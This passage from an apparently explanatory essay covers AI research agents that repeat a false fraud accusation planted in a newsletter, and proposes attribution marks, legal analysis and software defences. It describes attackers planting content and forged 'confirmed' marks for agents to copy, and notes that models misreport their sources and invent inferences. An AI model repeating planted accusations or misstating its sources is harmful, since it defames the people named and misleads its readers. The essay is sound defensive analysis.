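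In the main test, the linked passages supported 67 percent of the individual claims. The other third may still be true, because Oumi looked only at the passages Google had highlighted, and another part of the same page may have supported the claim. Google objected that real users don't ask such questions and that SimpleQA contains errors. Oumi sells tools for building this kind of judge, and the hand check that Webb describes covered only 25 accurate overviews, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The larger finding, that overviews often go beyond their sources, matches what happened to the Munich publisher.

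But even perfect scores on this test would not protect Ostrey. The newsletter fully supports the statement that Ostrey faces prosecution, because the attacker wrote that statement into it. A citation checker would pass variants 1 and 2 and flag only the missing source in variant 3 and the invented explanation in variant 4.

The figure on clicks comes from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025 rather than self-reports. On pages with an AI summary, users clicked a link inside the summary in 1 percent of visits. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits to those pages, compared with 15 percent of visits to pages without a summary.

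The 1 percent is approximate because the researchers reran the searches in April and recorded at most three links from each summary. The comparison also doesn't prove that summaries discourage clicking. Full questions produce summaries more often than short searches do, and the people who ask them may just want a quick answer. A manager about to choose a supplier has more reason to look at a source. Still, people rarely follow links, so a supplier can't count on readers discovering that way that the newsletter has no named owner.

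### A mark for each accusation

A more useful mark would be written in ordinary words next to any sentence that accuses a named person or company of serious misconduct. It would show whether the sentence is a quotation, a paraphrase or the agent's own inference, where it came from, and what any check found. Oumi's judge already sorts claims into categories such as "inferred" and "embellishment", so software can attempt this kind of labelling. If the agent had looked for the prosecution in court records, the Ostrey variants could look like this.

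| Variant | Sentence in the report | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Ostrey Castings is facing prosecution for fraud" | Quotation from newsletter.example, owner unknown. Unconfirmed: no court record found |
| 2 | According to the newsletter, Ostrey is facing fraud charges | Paraphrase of newsletter.example, owner unknown. Unconfirmed: no court record found |
| 3 | Ostrey is facing fraud charges | Paraphrase of newsletter.example, owner unknown. Unconfirmed: no court record found |
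| 4 | Ostrey's finance director left because of the prosecution | AI inference from newsletter.example and tradenews.example; neither gives a reason for the departure. Unconfirmed: no court record found for the prosecution |

The mark on variant 3 restores the source that the sentence left out. If the agent had not searched any records, the marks would need to read "not checked", because a search that finds nothing gives the manager more reason for doubt than no search at all.

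Readers can see such a mark without clicking, and anyone who copies the sentence can copy the mark with it. The supplier can put the same information in content credentials for programs to read.

Quotations are easy to identify if software copied them from the page. Telling a paraphrase from an inference takes judgment, which should not be left to the model that wrote the sentence, since models often misreport what they relied on. A separate program could compare the sentence with its sources and choose "AI inference" when in doubt, because calling an invention a paraphrase would blame the newsletter for something it never published.

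Marking every sentence would make a report tiresome, and readers would soon ignore the marks. But if the agent marks only accusations, readers may assume that somebody has verified the rest. A line at the top of the report could explain which sentences are marked.

### What the mark could change in law

Marking an accusation with its source is no defence under the republication rule. Marking it "unconfirmed" would help more, because § 602 of the Restatement requires the accusation to be presented as a rumour, and the word does that even next to a quotation that states it as fact.

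In Germany, the mark could affect whether readers think the supplier has adopted the accusation. Links helped Google in Berlin but not in Munich, where the false claims appeared on none of the linked pages. A visible attribution would strengthen the supplier's case in variants 1 to 3. In variant 4, the mark is an admission that the agent made the connection. Anyone who compared the report with its sources would find that out, so the supplier gives up little by admitting it, and the manager gets a warning.

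The warnings in *Walters* covered ChatGPT's output in general. A mark on one sentence is a better warning, because it identifies the claim the reader should doubt. But a supplier that has received a convincing complaint should stop sending out the accusation, even marked "unconfirmed".

Marking a sentence cannot change who wrote it. Labeling the agent's own wording as a quotation would not make it the attacker's information under section 230, and the false label would probably count against the supplier. The labels required by Article 50 have even less effect, because the European Commission advises that they should not influence whether the content is lawful under other rules.

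### Forged and missing marks

Anyone can type a mark made of ordinary words. The attacker could add "Confirmed by court record" to the newsletter page, hoping the agent copies it along with the accusation. The supplier's software should therefore write the marks itself after the model has finished, and display them in a part of the report that neither the model nor a web page can write to. It should also remove imitations from incoming text. An email has no protected area, so the recipient can check a mark there only if it links to the supplier's signed record.

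The attacker can forge the source instead of the mark. If the newsletter falsely credits its story to Reuters, the agent might report that Reuters made the accusation. The mark should name the page the agent read, and could add that the page credits Reuters but the agent found no such story from Reuters.

Marks are also easy to lose when agents work together. Suppose a research agent passes variant 3 and its mark to a purchasing agent, which shortens them to "According to our research, Ostrey is facing fraud charges". The accusation now seems to come from the manufacturer's own research. Article 50 does not prevent this because, in the European Commission's view, the marking duty does not cover messages that only agents read.

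The safer design sends the mark as separate data, as Peters-Gill and colleagues did with trust labels, so the second model cannot shorten it. When the purchasing agent rewrites or combines sentences, software can then attach every original source to the new sentence and mark it as an inference if any part of it was one. The new sentence also keeps the weakest result of any earlier check, unless the agent runs a new check. If an accusation arrives without a mark, the software should treat its source as unknown and look for the source before the agent repeats the accusation.

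People will remove marks too. If the manager deletes "unconfirmed" and forwards the accusation to other buyers, the supplier can use its log to prove that the report carried the warning, but the buyers will read only the accusation.
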